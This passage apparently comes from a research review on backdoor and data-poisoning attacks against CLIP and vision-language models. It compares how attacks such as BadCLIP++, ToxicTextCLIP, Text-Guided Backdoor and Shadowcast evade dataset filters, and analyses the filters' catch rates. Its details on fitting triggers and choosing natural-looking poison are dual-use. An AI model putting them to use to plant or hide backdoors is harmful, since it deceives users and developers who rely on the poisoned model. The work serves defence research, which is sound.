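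A second experiment used BadCLIP++, a later version of the attack. Li and colleagues removed the 5% of pairs whose average rank on the CLIP score and three density measures was most suspicious. After retraining, the attack succeeded 87.87% of the time, compared with 88.80% after removing the same number of pairs at random and 88.67% after removing none. Removing all the poisoned pairs reduced the success rate to 5.6%. Removing the pairs that looked most suspicious on average therefore barely weakened the attack, though a better combination of measures might have done more, because averaging four can hide a useful one.

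### Do the contributions really add up?

The derivation depends on a first-order approximation, which is most reliable for small changes to the training data. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested how well the approximation works when groups of examples are removed. They worried that a group might matter a great deal even if removing any one of its examples changed little. For each of five datasets, they formed 1,700 groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the data and compared the predicted effect of removing each group with the result of retraining.

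The approximation ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but it usually underestimated their effect, often by a wide margin. Koh and colleagues also constructed counterexamples in which these patterns do not hold. Their models were simple linear classifiers. For neural networks, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) reports that influence estimates are often a poor match for the true effect of removing an example, although they can still help find influential or mislabelled examples.

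If the approximation also underestimates the effect of poison, the remainder *R* contains the part it misses. Li and colleagues assume but do not prove that |*R*| is smaller than *κ*. Without that assumption, interactions between pairs could make an attack succeed even if no single pattern had a positive first-order contribution.

The results reported for ToxicTextCLIP suggest that the effects of poisoned pairs do not simply add up. The filter removed more than nine-tenths of the poisoned pairs, but the attack's success rate fell only from 81.16% to 78.98%. If every poisoned pair had contributed equally, the rate would have fallen to about 8%. The pairs that escaped may have been unusually influential. The success rate may also have saturated, since a test image counts as a success once the target caption ranks first, and raising that caption's score further has no effect on the rate. A measure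 such as the margin between the two best captions would be a better choice for *J*.

### Poisoned pairs need not resemble each other

Looking for poisoned pairs with very similar gradients, as the example with an average cosine of 0.5 might suggest, would fail against attacks that Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) studied in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*. In these attacks on image classifiers, the attacker makes small changes to correctly labelled images. For the attack to work, the average gradient of these images has to approximate the gradient that the target image would have with the wrong label.

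Tests of different combinations of 500 poisoned images showed that only about 8% were responsible for the attack's success when the model trained from scratch. The gradients of these effective images moved towards the target's gradient during training but became very different from one another. These images did not have the highest loss or the lowest confidence, and filters based on those scores discarded more clean images without stopping the attack.

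The poisoned pairs' gradients don't need to be very similar to each other, because they only have to agree in one direction. Suppose each unit-length gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with the attacker's direction and the gradients are otherwise unrelated. The cosine between any two of them is then only 0.3², or 0.09, but their mean still has a component of 0.3 in the attacker's direction, however many there are. These attacks targeted labelled image data, not CLIP, so the 8% figure may not carry over, but the same geometry applies to CLIP.

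### Can a defender see the influence before training?

The lower bound concerns influence on the victim model, which normally can't be measured without training the model. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) starts from the similar premise that a few malicious examples must be highly influential to change a prediction. It measures influence with gradients recorded during training on the suspect data.

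Even with those gradients, standard methods can miss important examples. An example that the model already fits has a small loss and therefore a small gradient, so these methods rank it as unimportant. In one test with 150 planted images among 10,000 others, they consistently failed to rank the planted images highly. Correcting for the size of the loss increased the area under the precision-recall curve by up to 25 times. Poisoned pairs whose captions suit their images may be missed for the same reason, since the victim model can easily learn to match them.

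*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a defence for models that summarise text, also assumes that poison must have disproportionate influence. It trains the model on the suspect data, scores every training example by its influence on 1,000 clean documents, and then runs a second check on the 20% with the largest scores. Its use of a second check suggests that high influence alone is not enough to identify the poison.

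A defender who filters before training can only examine fixed embeddings from a reference encoder. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not guarantee that poisoned pairs will look different in these embeddings. They compared six measures of how pairs relate to each other in the embeddings with each pair's influence, estimated from the victim model's gradients. The rank correlation reached 0.76 on two measures for BadCLIP, but the correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.26 for Text-Guided Backdoor, an attack that uses an ordinary word as part of its trigger.

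Whether a poisoned pair can be detected also depends on the encoder used to check it. Li and colleagues built a filter from these six measures and tested it with two public CLIP encoders. On BadCLIP++, the filter caught every poisoned pair with a ResNet-50 but only 1% with a ViT-B/16. On C² Attack, which uses a concept as its trigger, it caught none with the ResNet-50 and 99.58% with the ViT-B/16. Each attack's poisoned pairs were identical in both runs, so their influence on the victim model did not change.

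## Which attack designs imitate ordinary associations?

A poisoned pair can look ordinary in several ways. Its trigger may also appear in clean data, its caption may read like any other, or its image and text may match closely according to a reference encoder. Few attacks do all three, so detection depends partly on which parts of the pair a design leaves unnatural.

Unless otherwise noted, the success rates in this section come from the researchers who designed the attacks. They tested on different tasks with different amounts of poison, so the figures can't be used to rank the attacks.

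### Triggers that already resemble the target

In a crude backdoor, the patch has no connection to the target, such as bananas, until training links the two. *BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) fits the patch to the target beforehand, so that a clean CLIP model already places patched photographs close to captions about bananas and photographs of real bananas. Part of the false association therefore exists before the poisoning begins, and training has to change the model's parameters only slightly to complete it.

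This weakens the mismatch that a CLIP-score filter measures, at least if the filter's reference encoder resembles the model used to fit the patch. The pair would still look wrong to a human reader, who would see, say, a photograph of a fish with a strange square in it and a caption about bananas. Li and colleagues reported conflicting catch rates for BadCLIP, so it is unclear how well the patch evades such a filter.

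Liang, Zhu and colleagues designed the backdoor mainly to survive checks and repairs on a finished model, rather than to evade dataset filters. A careful user might search the model's encoder for backdoors or fine-tune it (train it further) on clean data. They poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 pairs, or 0.3%, and used the data to fine-tune OpenAI's released CLIP model. The attack succeeded 98.81% of the time. After repair with CleanCLIP, it still succeeded 89.60% of the time, compared with 17.13% for an attack using a plain patch.

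They also tested a defence close to dataset filtering. It scored the training pairs with a pretrained CLIP model, removed the 2,000 most suspicious ones and fine-tuned on the rest. BadCLIP then succeeded 89.03% of the time and the plain patch 70.01%, so the filter was weak even against the crude attack.

Two attacks presented at CVPR 2024 are called BadCLIP. In this section, the name refers to the one with the fitted patch. The other, by Bai, Gao and colleagues, uses learned triggers in both the image and the text, and it acts while a user adapts CLIP to a task by tuning its prompts.

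### Natural captions and what they cost

BadCLIP replaces each picture's caption with one about the target. Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *BadCLIP++*, thought any detector that compares image and text would notice this too easily. Their successor attack keeps the original caption and adds a phrase about the target, so part of the text still describes the picture. Its trigger looks like a QR code, which people are used to seeing on posters and packaging.

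BadCLIP++ also challenges the assumption behind density detectors that images with a trigger end up in a region of their own. It fits the trigger so that the patched images lie close together and near the centre of the real banana images.

The natural captions made the attack much weaker, as Liang, Jing and colleagues found when they introduced their changes one at a time:

| Version of the attack | Success without a defence | Success after CleanCLIP |
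|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP with replaced captions | 98.81% | 89.60% |
| BadCLIP with blended captions | 63.22% | 23.95% |
| Blended captions and a refitted trigger | 91.82% | 66.23% |
| The same, with pairs chosen because their captions suit the target | 98.92% | 81.13% |
| The same, with control over how the model trains | 99.99% | 99.98% |

The fourth row shows the best result available to an attacker who can only plant data. That version matches the original BadCLIP without a defence but survives CleanCLIP less often. The near-perfect figures in the last row require an attacker who trains and publishes the model, and filtering training data does not protect against that attacker.

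Liang, Jing and colleagues tested three existing data filters. The density method DAO caught 68.38% of the BadCLIP++ pairs and 78.32% of the pairs with a plain patch. VDC, which questions a vision-language model about each image, caught 58.21% of the BadCLIP++ pairs and 89.23% of the plain-patch pairs, and discarded more than a quarter of the clean data in both cases. It would have left about 630 of the 1,500 BadCLIP++ pairs in place. The comparison gives only detection rates, so it doesn't show whether the attack would have worked with the pairs that remained.

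VDC also detected only 64.35% of the pairs from the original BadCLIP, whose captions do not describe their pictures, so natural captions cannot explain the drop from 89%. The fitted trigger seems to be the main cause, perhaps because it also misleads the image encoder inside the vision-language model.

The third filter, PSBD, looks for unusual uncertainty in a model's predictions. It flagged about half of the clean data and only 0.3% of the BadCLIP++ pairs. The gap suggests that the score separated the two groups very well, but in the opposite direction from the one PSBD was designed for. Liang, Jing and colleagues conclude instead that the poisoned pairs are indistinguishable from clean ones, but in that case the filter would have flagged about half of them too. A defender who knew about the reversal could look for poison among the pairs that PSBD ranks as least suspicious.

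The paper's summary gives a success rate above 99.90% under nineteen defences, but its own results show 96.32% after a repair method called CleanerCLIP and 0.37% under SafeCLIP. Liang, Jing and colleagues dismiss SafeCLIP as impractical because the model's accuracy on clean images fell to 15.21%. But accuracy was only 20.94% when they used SafeCLIP on unpoisoned data, so the attack accounts for little of the loss.

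### Fluent text chosen to suit the target

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTextCLIP*, point out two problems for an attacker who copies real captions about a target. A real caption also describes the background of its picture, and details that do not suit the target weaken the attack. Suitable captions are scarce too. For more than half of the ImageNet classes, a collection of a million pairs had too few for an attack that needs only 30.

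ToxicTextCLIP selects captions whose background details fit the target and generates more like them. The resulting texts are fluent and varied, so they lack the stilted or repeated wording that a detector might search for.

However, the text suits the target, not necessarily the image paired with it. In the targeted version of the attack, a picture from one class still has captions about another, so a filter that compares pictures with their captions could in principle detect the mismatch.

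A backdoor version uses a chosen word or sentence as the trigger. Any text containing the trigger matches images of the attacker's chosen class, regardless of what else the text contains.

In the best results across several tests, targeted poisoning succeeded 95.83% of the time, and the attacker's target came first in 98.68% of backdoor cases. Li and colleagues measured a lower rate of 81.16% in their own set-up. Yao and colleagues report that the attack also got past CleanCLIP, SafeCLIP and RoCLIP, which trains on images matched with similar captions from a pool instead of their own. They tested these defences against a finished design whose stated aim was grammatical, plausible text.

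### An ordinary word as the trigger

Attackers have to insert most triggers themselves when the model is in use. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that avoids this by using a common word as the trigger. If the trigger in a shop's search engine is "T-shirt", customers activate the backdoor themselves whenever they search for one, and see the product the attacker wants to promote.

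The Text-Guided Backdoor attack poisons the data used to fine-tune a model for a particular task. Zhang and colleagues tested it mainly on composed image retrieval, in which the user supplies a picture and describes in text how the result should differ from it. On CIRR, a dataset of everyday photographs, the word "flower" was meant to retrieve a picture of Hello Kitty. On FashionIQ, a dataset of clothing, the trigger was "red".

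A natural trigger such as the word "flower" also appears in many clean examples, and the model keeps learning the word's normal meaning from them. A strange patch does not have this disadvantage, because no clean picture contains it. Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of poisoning the data that leave different numbers of these clean examples. The shares in the second column are calculated from their counts.

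| How the attacker poisons the word | Share of the word's examples that point to the target | CIRR: target in the top 5 | FashionIQ: target in the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes every existing example | 100% | 99.54% | 100% |
| Changes some existing examples | about 60% | 73.52% | 69.39% |
| Adds altered copies of other examples | about 37.5% | 56.62% | 32.94% |
| Adds examples with text from a language model | about 37.5% | 2.28% | 0.64% |

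The attack works almost perfectly only if the attacker can rewrite every training example that contains the trigger word. An attacker who can only add examples has to outweigh the honest ones. Fluent text is also not enough. In the last row, the language model's sentences contained the trigger word but had no particular connection to the pictures, and the attack failed almost completely. This version also did the most damage to ordinary searches on CIRR, where the right image appeared in the top five 61.69% of the time, compared with 70.48% for a clean model.

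Zhang and colleagues used a pretrained CLIP model to test whether a similarity threshold could detect the poisoned examples. The distances of clean and poisoned examples largely overlapped, but the team had chosen a target for this test that resembled the trigger. The trigger was the word "tank", as in tank top, and the target was a matching image. The main experiments link "flower" and "red" to Hello Kitty, and the overlap for "tank" does not show that those examples would evade a threshold.

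A target image related to the search term does not seem to weaken the attack. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Hello Kitty with a flower-like image on CIRR, the success rate stayed about the same. An attacker can therefore choose an association closer to normal usage, but the attack may then do less harm, since people who search for flowers see something like a flower.

An attacker can also deliberately weaken Text-Guided Backdoor, because a search engine that always returned the same product would attract attention. Zhang and colleagues could reduce the rate at which the target appeared in the top ten on CIRR from 100% to 5.21% by slightly altering the images in the poisoned examples during training. Opposite alterations made the backdoor more durable. Five epochs of training on clean data reduced the basic attack's success rate from 100% to about 10%, but the strengthened version's rate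 stayed above 60%.

### A concept that is already in the picture

*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) proposes C² Attack, which uses a concept that occurs naturally in the training images as the trigger, much as a text attack might use a common word. A separate concept extractor measures how strongly each image expresses various concepts. The attack adds nothing to any image, so it can't be detected by searching for patches, noise or other traces of editing.

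C² Attack targets classifiers built on CLIP. The paper argues that backdoors in general work by changing which concepts such a classifier detects in an image, and that an attacker can therefore use concepts directly as triggers. The poison still has to link images that contain the concept to the wrong class, and this mismatch is more visible the further that class is from what the image shows.

*Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) extends the idea to models that produce text. One variant poisons the data using concepts implicit in natural images. Another uses a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts human-readable concepts and then bases its answer on them. By changing the predicted concepts, the attacker can make the model output labels that did not appear in the backdoor training. This variant needs little or no poisoned data, so a filter on the training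 pairs may have very little to examine.

The dilution seen with the word "flower" should also affect visual concepts. If an attacker plants *m* examples with the trigger concept, and *n* clean examples also contain it, the share that supports the false association is

$$\text{poisoned share of the concept}=\frac{m}{m+n}$$

Suppose that 300 poisoned pairs, all using the same concept, are hidden among 3 million. If the concept appears in 0.001% of the clean images, it has 30 clean examples, and poisoned pairs make up 91% of the total for that concept. If it appears in 0.1%, it has 3,000 clean examples and the poisoned share is 9%. At 10%, the share is 0.1%. The attacker needs a concept that is common enough to look normal but rare enough for the poison to dominate. The results for Text-Guided Backdoor suggest that the success rate falls along with this share, although those experiments used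 words and fine-tuning, so the exact relationship may differ for visual concepts.

A natural trigger also gives the attacker less control over when the backdoor acts, because any user's photograph that contains the concept can activate it. This helps an attacker who wants to affect many users, but people may notice the errors sooner.

### Plausible pairs without a trigger

Yang and colleagues made searches for sheep return aeroplanes without using a trigger, but their image-text pairs were visibly wrong. *Shadowcast* (2024) has a similar aim but uses pairs whose image and text look matched to a person. It targets vision-language models such as LLaVA.

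The victims are ordinary users who ask harmless questions. The attack can make the model mislabel an image, as older attacks on classifiers do. It can also make the model write text that misleads users in more complex ways than naming the wrong object.

The stated test of stealth is human inspection, but a pair that passes it may still fail a similarity filter. If a pair looks right to a person and still teaches the model something false, the model's encoder must represent the image differently from the way a person sees it. A reference encoder similar to the victim's may distort the image in the same way and give the pair a low CLIP score, because the text describes what a person sees. An encoder of a different type may be unaffected and give the pair a normal score.

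MP-Nav, an attack presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, also shifts one concept towards another without a trigger.

*Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) instead uses a mismatch in meaning between image and text as the trigger for its attack, BadSem. The backdoor activates when the user's text disagrees with the picture about an object or its colour. In tests on four types of vision-language model and two datasets, the attack's success rate was nearly perfect, and none of the defences tried reduced it effectively.

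BadSem's trigger is the mismatch between image and text, so the attack cannot work without it. A filter that compares the two should therefore have a better chance against BadSem than against Shadowcast. But the mismatch can be as small as one wrong word, such as "red" in a caption for a blue car, and many unpoisoned captions contain mistakes of that size. A question about the car's colour would reveal the error more reliably than a single similarity score for the whole pair.

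### What the attacker must control

The designs make different demands on the attacker:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the design is meant to get past |
|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | Control of images and captions, and a CLIP model for fitting the trigger | Backdoor searches in the finished encoder, and fine-tuning on clean data |
| BadCLIP++ | The same, and control of training for the most durable version | Checks of image against text, and fine-tuning on clean data |
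| ToxicTextCLIP | Control of the captions of chosen images, and a public CLIP model | Readers who look for odd text |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Control of fine-tuning data, and of the training process for adjusting its strength | Users who would notice an artificial trigger |
| C² Attack | Influence over a classifier's training data, and a concept extractor | Searches for something added to the image |
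| Shadowcast | Control of images and text | Human inspection |

In ToxicTextCLIP, Yao and colleagues assume the least privileged attacker, who can upload between 1 and 10,000 pairs but has no knowledge of the victim model and no guarantee that the pairs will end up in the dataset. The strongest form of Text-Guided Backdoor requires an attacker who can rewrite existing examples. Zhang and colleagues consider a merchant who trains the shop's own search model. The attacker is then also the developer, and there may be nobody independent filtering the data.

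Someone who buys an expired web domain controls only the images, so they could carry out the clean-label patch attack. They could not carry out ToxicTextCLIP or either version of BadCLIP as their designers describe them, because these attacks require new or altered captions.

A trigger fitted to one model can also work against others. Liang, Jing and colleagues fitted BadCLIP++ to a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder, then used the poison to attack four other models without controlling their training. They tested each model by training a simple classifier on its embeddings. The attack success rate was 98.74% for a CLIP model with a vision transformer and between 76.92% and 86.11% for three models of other designs. The plain patch reached 0.05% on the vision transformer and between 31% and 51% on the others.

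The headline figures can also obscure how much poisoned data an attack needs. BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ used a poisoning rate of 0.3%, thirty times the rate Carlini and Terzis used for their backdoors. Text-Guided Backdoor changed 0.4% of the training examples on CIRR and 8.5% on FashionIQ to reach its highest success rates. An attacker can achieve such rates more easily in a small fine-tuning set than in a web-scale dataset.

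Li and colleagues distinguish attacks that keep the pairs plausible from adaptive attacks. ToxicTextCLIP, Text-Guided Backdoor and Shadowcast are in the first group, since their stated aims concern natural text, natural triggers and human inspection. C² Attack also relies on looking natural. BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ are harder to place. Neither shapes its poison against a named data filter, but both fit the trigger by raising the similarity between patched images and target captions in a CLIP model, which is the quantity a CLIP-score filter uses.

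## How many natural-looking poisons do the detectors miss?

Attack papers usually test their own designs against a few filters and use different data, so the catch rates they report are hard to compare. Li and colleagues appear to have run the broadest common test so far, using three existing filters on 19 attack configurations. The filters were a CLIP-score threshold, VDC (which questions a vision-language model about each image), and the local-density detector from *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*.

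Eight of the attacks poison models that match images with text, and nine poison models that write text about images. The other two come from research on image-only training, and for these Li and colleagues used each image's class name as its caption. The datasets ranged from 512 to about 592,000 examples, and the poisoning rates came from the original papers or their code.

The results come from a September 2026 preprint that introduces a competing filter, so its authors had an interest in the other three doing badly. They used each one's published settings where these existed. They plan to release their filter's code once a venue accepts the paper.

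### Nearly all or hardly any

The table lists nine of the 19 attacks. The CLIP-score filter discarded between 3.5% and 5.2% of the clean pairs in every test, so removing the same share of pairs at random would have caught about 5% of the poison.

| Attack | Caught by CLIP score | Caught by VDC (clean pairs discarded) | Caught by local density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor | 97.4% | 98.4% (31.0%) | 4.8% |
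| BadCLIP | 97.7% | 94.9% (31.0%) | 13.2% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% | 93.8% (31.1%) | 0% |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.3% | 89.7% (31.0%) | 6.3% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 9.1% | 74.7% (65.5%) | 4.0% |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | 7.9% | 14.8% (10.0%) | 3.8% |
| C² Attack | 1.1% | 18.3% (25.2%) | 4.4% |
| Shadowcast | 0% | 14.0% (23.4%) | 50.0% |
| MP-Nav | 0% | 0% (23.4%) | 10.0% |
| Mean of all 19 attacks | 36.5% | 46.9% (23.0%) | 7.4% |

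The CLIP score filter caught more than 93% of the poisoned pairs from each of six attacks and less than 27% from each of the other 13, so its average of 36.5% is not typical of any attack. Its average over those 13 was 8.4%, only slightly better than random removal. Two of the 13, CorruptEncoder and CBV, hardly worked even without a defence (0.02% and 4.4% success), so their catch rates are weak evidence of how well the filter detects dangerous poison.

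The simplest filter caught nearly all of the poisoned pairs from BadCLIP and ToxicTextCLIP, although both attacks are more refined than a plain patch. ToxicTextCLIP's captions read naturally but don't match their images. Attacks that rely on a plausible link between concepts, such as Shadowcast and Concept-Guided Backdoor, mostly went undetected.

The catch rate was 97.7% for BadCLIP but 26.3% for BadCLIP++, which keeps the original caption and adds a phrase about the target. This suggests that the caption has a large effect on detection. The trigger also changed, so the caption may not account for the whole difference.

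Despite Shadowcast's result of 0%, its pairs matched less well than clean ones in a separate experiment by Li and colleagues. The pairs' median CLIP score differed from the clean median in the suspicious direction, by about half the interquartile range of the clean scores. But few pairs crossed a threshold set for 5% false positives. If clean scores follow a bell curve, a defender would have to discard about 23% of the clean data to catch half of the Shadowcast pairs.

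The 0% catch rate for MP-Nav is imprecise. Every catch rate the preprint reports for this attack is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the test used only about 20 poisoned pairs. With so few, a filter that catches 14% of such pairs on average would still catch none about one time in twenty.

The result for C² Attack is harder to explain, and the preprint gives no reason for it. The attack has to attach the wrong class to its images, which should lower their CLIP scores, but the filter caught only 1.1% of the poisoned pairs while discarding 5.1% of the clean ones.

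BadSem's poisoned pairs were only slightly easier to find than Shadowcast's, even though BadSem's trigger is itself a mismatch between image and text. The CLIP score caught 13.2% of the BadSem pairs, and VDC caught 32.4% while discarding 10.7% of the clean pairs.

Defenders of ordinary image classifiers have met the same limit. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a public CLIP model to find images with improbable labels. This works for attacks that change the label, but not for clean-label attacks, where the label is right. The defense therefore adds a signal that a reference encoder alone cannot provide, which is each image's loss in a model trained on the suspect data for five epochs. Clean-label poison has an unusually low loss in that model because the trigger makes the label easy to predict.

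### The price of VDC's higher average

VDC had the highest average catch rate of the three filters, but it also discarded 23% of the clean data. If poison makes up a small share *ε* of the dataset before filtering and *ε′* afterwards, then

$$\frac{\varepsilon'}{\varepsilon}\approx\frac{1-\text{poison recall}}{1-\text{false-positive rate}}$$

Based on the average figures, VDC lowers the poisoned share of the data by about 31% and the CLIP score lowers it by about 34%. VDC has no advantage by this measure, although it leaves fewer poisoned pairs in total.

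The poisoned share of the remaining data matters most when a trigger also occurs in clean data, as it does in Text-Guided Backdoor. VDC removed 75% of that attack's poison but also 66% of the clean examples, so the poisoned share fell by only about a quarter.

VDC was most useful against BadCLIP++, where it caught 89.7% of the poisoned pairs and the CLIP score caught 26.3%. When a caption includes an added phrase about something not in the picture, the overall similarity may still be passable, but a question about the added object reveals the error. On the targeted poisoning of Carlini and Terzis, VDC did no better than chance, catching 32% of the poison and discarding 31% of the clean data, while the CLIP score caught all of the poison. Those captions are plainly wrong, so the principle of checking captions with questions does not explain VDC's failure.

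### Two catch rates for BadCLIP

The 97.7% figure for BadCLIP conflicts with the 2% from the same preprint's experiment on weak and strong versions of five attacks. The two experiments roughly agree on the other four attacks, with catch rates of 0% and 2% for Shadowcast, 0% and 10% for MP-Nav, 9% and 12% for Text-Guided Backdoor, and 8% and 13% for Concept-Guided Backdoor.

The two experiments must have scored different pairs or used different encoders, because neither the threshold nor the amount of poison can explain the conflicting results. In the second experiment, the CLIP scores of BadCLIP's pairs had almost the same distribution as those of clean pairs, with medians that differed by only 3% of the interquartile range of the clean scores. No threshold could catch 98% of such pairs and spare 96% of the clean ones. The amount of poison cannot explain the difference because a fixed threshold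 catches the same share of similar poisoned pairs however many there are.

Training results support the high detection figure, at least for the pairs in the main comparison. BadCLIP's success rate fell by 69.5 percentage points after CLIP-score filtering and by 69.7 points after Li and colleagues' own filter, which removed 99.2% of the poison. A filter that caught only 2% of the poison would be unlikely to work almost as well.

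The captions are one possible explanation. Li and colleagues write that BadCLIP keeps natural captions in the second experiment, whereas the original design replaces each caption with one about the target. If the poisoned pairs in that experiment kept captions that matched their images, their CLIP scores should be normal. But "natural" may only mean that the replacement captions came from real data.

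The other possible explanation is the encoder, since BadCLIP's fitted trigger may raise the score only with some CLIP models. The preprint's own filter uses a ViT-B/32, but the preprint doesn't specify the encoder for the CLIP-score filter in the main comparison. Determining which explanation is right would require the two sets of poisoned pairs and their scores.

### Why did local density fail on a plain patch?

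The second conflict is between two research groups that ran the same density detector on the patch backdoor.

| | Huang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 2.3 million from CC3M | About 100,000 from CC3M |
| Poisoned share | 0.01% in the main test | About 0.5% |
| Source of the embeddings | A CLIP model trained on the poisoned data | The detector's published settings, no encoder named |
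| Result | 95% caught, 0.28% of clean pairs discarded | 4.8% caught, 4.95% of clean pairs discarded |

The poisoned share of 0.5% is an estimate based on the detectors' catch rates. In the main comparison, the rates for this attack are all multiples of 0.2%, which is consistent with 500 poisoned pairs.

The difference in poisoning rate is not the cause. Huang and colleagues also tested the patch at rates of 0.1% and 1%, one below this estimate and one above it, and all three of their density measures had an AUC of 100% at both rates.

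The two groups also report different measures, but this cannot explain the gap either, because a detector that catches 95% of the poison at a false-positive rate of 0.28% would catch at least as much at a rate of 5%.

An unsuitable image encoder could explain only part of it. With a ViT-B/16 and 0.1% poison, Huang and colleagues' DAO measure had an AUC of 95.27%. If the scores of clean and poisoned pairs follow bell curves of equal width, the measure would catch about three-quarters of the poison at a false-positive rate of 5%. Both groups base their attacks on Carlini and Terzis's, but the preprint does not describe its patch, so the triggers may still differ.

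Dataset size may matter because the detector needs a model that has learned the backdoor. Huang and colleagues trained their model for 30 epochs in batches of 1,024, or about 67,000 updates on 2.3 million pairs. The same settings on 100,000 pairs give about 2,900 updates, perhaps too few for the model to learn the backdoor well.

The patch attack seems to have been unstable on the small dataset. Li and colleagues compared each defence with its own undefended model. The attack must have succeeded at least 87.5% of the time on the undefended model for VDC, because VDC lowered the success rate by 87.5 points. It succeeded at most 47.5% of the time on the undefended model for their own filter, because the filter lowered the rate by 37.5 points, to 10% or less. Most of the changes reported for this attack are multiples of 12.5 points, which suggests that the test had only eight cases.

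A catch rate of 4.8% with 4.95% false positives is about what random removal would produce, so the scores contained no useful information about the patch. Another possible explanation is that the embeddings came from a clean public encoder, but the published method does not use one, and Li and colleagues state that they followed official implementations where available.

The results of Liang, Jing and colleagues also disagree with the preprint's. In their tests, the DAO detector caught more than two-thirds of the poisoned pairs from both the plain patch attack and BadCLIP++. The two studies may have discarded different amounts of clean data, but the gap between their results is large for both attacks.

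The detector's average of 7.4% is therefore weak evidence of how well it works with properly trained embeddings. The average also includes three tests, on ToxicTextCLIP, targeted poisoning and PoisonedEncoder, in which the detector removed no pairs, clean or poisoned. Excluding those tests raises the average only to 8.8%. Settling the question would require running the detector on 100,000 pairs with a model that had demonstrably learned the backdoor.

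Density can also reveal poison that the CLIP score misses. The detector caught half of the Shadowcast pairs. In a separate experiment with a public CLIP model, Li and colleagues used a simple measure of image density to catch 75% of the MP-Nav pairs at a false-positive rate of 5%. MP-Nav selects images that cluster in one visual neighbourhood, so they stand out even though each pair looks plausible.

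### When a high catch rate doesn't stop the attack

The CLIP-score filter, VDC and Li and colleagues' own filter each caught between 91% and 94% of the poison from ToxicTextCLIP, but only the CLIP-score filter weakened the attack. After retraining, the attack's success rate was 46 percentage points lower with the CLIP-score filter, practically unchanged with VDC, and about one point higher with Li and colleagues' filter.

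Li and colleagues' control experiment for this attack also tested the effect of removing clean pairs:

| What they removed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.16% |
| Only the poisoned pairs that their filter detected | 78.98% |
| Everything that their filter flagged, including clean pairs | 91.72% |
| Randomly chosen clean pairs | 94.42% |
| All the poisoned pairs | 1.55% |

The catch rates for ToxicTextCLIP are consistent with a set of 900 poisoned pairs, in which case the filter would have missed 78. Carlini and Terzis's targeted poisoning sometimes worked with only three pairs in a dataset thirty times as large, so 78 could plausibly be enough for the attack to succeed.

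Each row comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences are unreliable. Without a defence, the same attack succeeded 93.1% of the time in the main comparison and 81.16% here, a gap of about 12 points. The apparent increase after removing clean pairs is about the same size, so it could be chance, though it could also be real, because fewer clean examples then counteract the poison. The drop to 1.55% is far too large to be chance variation between runs.

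The CLIP score may have done better than VDC, despite an almost equal catch rate, because of which poisoned pairs it missed. A CLIP-score threshold leaves the pairs whose captions match their images best. The victim model can partly match these pairs without learning the false association, so it may learn less of that association from them. Nobody has tested this explanation for ToxicTextCLIP.

The problem is milder with BadCLIP++. VDC removed almost 90% of the poisoned pairs, but the attack's success rate fell by only 24 points. Li and colleagues' own filter removed every poisoned pair and reduced the success rate by 88 points.

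Attack success can also fall sharply when a detector catches few of the poisoned pairs. The CLIP score caught only 9.1% of the pairs from Text-Guided Backdoor, but the success rate fell by 48 points, whereas VDC caught 75% and the rate fell by less than three. This attack's success rate varies greatly between training runs. In a repeated test without any defence, it averaged 34%, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points over three runs. When Li and colleagues removed pairs at random, the standard deviation was 22 points. A drop of 48 points in a single comparison is therefore weak evidence that the filter removed the pairs that made the attack work.

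## Which other defences work when single pairs look ordinary?

A defender who cannot spot poisoned pairs one at a time can look for patterns across the whole dataset instead. The defender can also leave the poison in place and either keep the model from learning the false association or remove it after training.

### Comparing each pair with its neighbours

Li and colleagues built their filter, TraceGuard, on the idea that poisoned pairs must share a pattern to influence training. It computes six features for every pair with a fixed reference encoder, so the defender does not have to train the victim model first.

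The simplest feature, image-to-text support, measures whether a pair's caption resembles the captions of similar pictures. If *T<sub>i</sub>* is the embedding of the *i*-th caption and NN<sub>*k*</sub>(*i*) is the set of the *k* pairs with the most similar images, then

$$S_{\text{image}\to\text{text}}(i)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in \mathrm{NN}_k(i)}\langle T_i,T_j\rangle$$

TraceGuard uses 10 neighbours. If a photograph of a dog has a caption about bananas, its neighbours are other dog photographs with captions about dogs, so support for the banana caption is low. A CLIP score compares a caption with its own picture, whereas this feature compares it with the captions of similar pictures.

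| Feature | What it measures | Suspicious if |
|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text support | Similarity of the caption to the captions of similar images | Low |
| Text-to-image support | Similarity of the image to the images of similar captions | Low |
| Neighbour disagreement | Whether moving to a similar image and then to a similar caption leads to different pairs than the reverse order | High |
| Support gap | How much less similar a pair's neighbours are in the other medium | High |
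| Phrase frequency | Share of the dataset that contains the pair's most common short phrase | High |
| Erasure gain | How much image-to-text support rises when one phrase is deleted | High |

Erasure gain is a suitable defence against attacks such as BadCLIP++, whose captions describe the picture and then mention the target, because deleting the mention of the target should bring the caption closer to the captions of similar pictures.

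No single feature works for every attack. In a test on five attacks, with the threshold set to flag 5% of clean pairs, neighbour disagreement caught 90% of the Shadowcast pairs and 75% of the MP-Nav pairs. Phrase frequency caught every pair from Text-Guided Backdoor and 58% of those from Concept-Guided Backdoor. The best feature for BadCLIP caught only 28% of its pairs.

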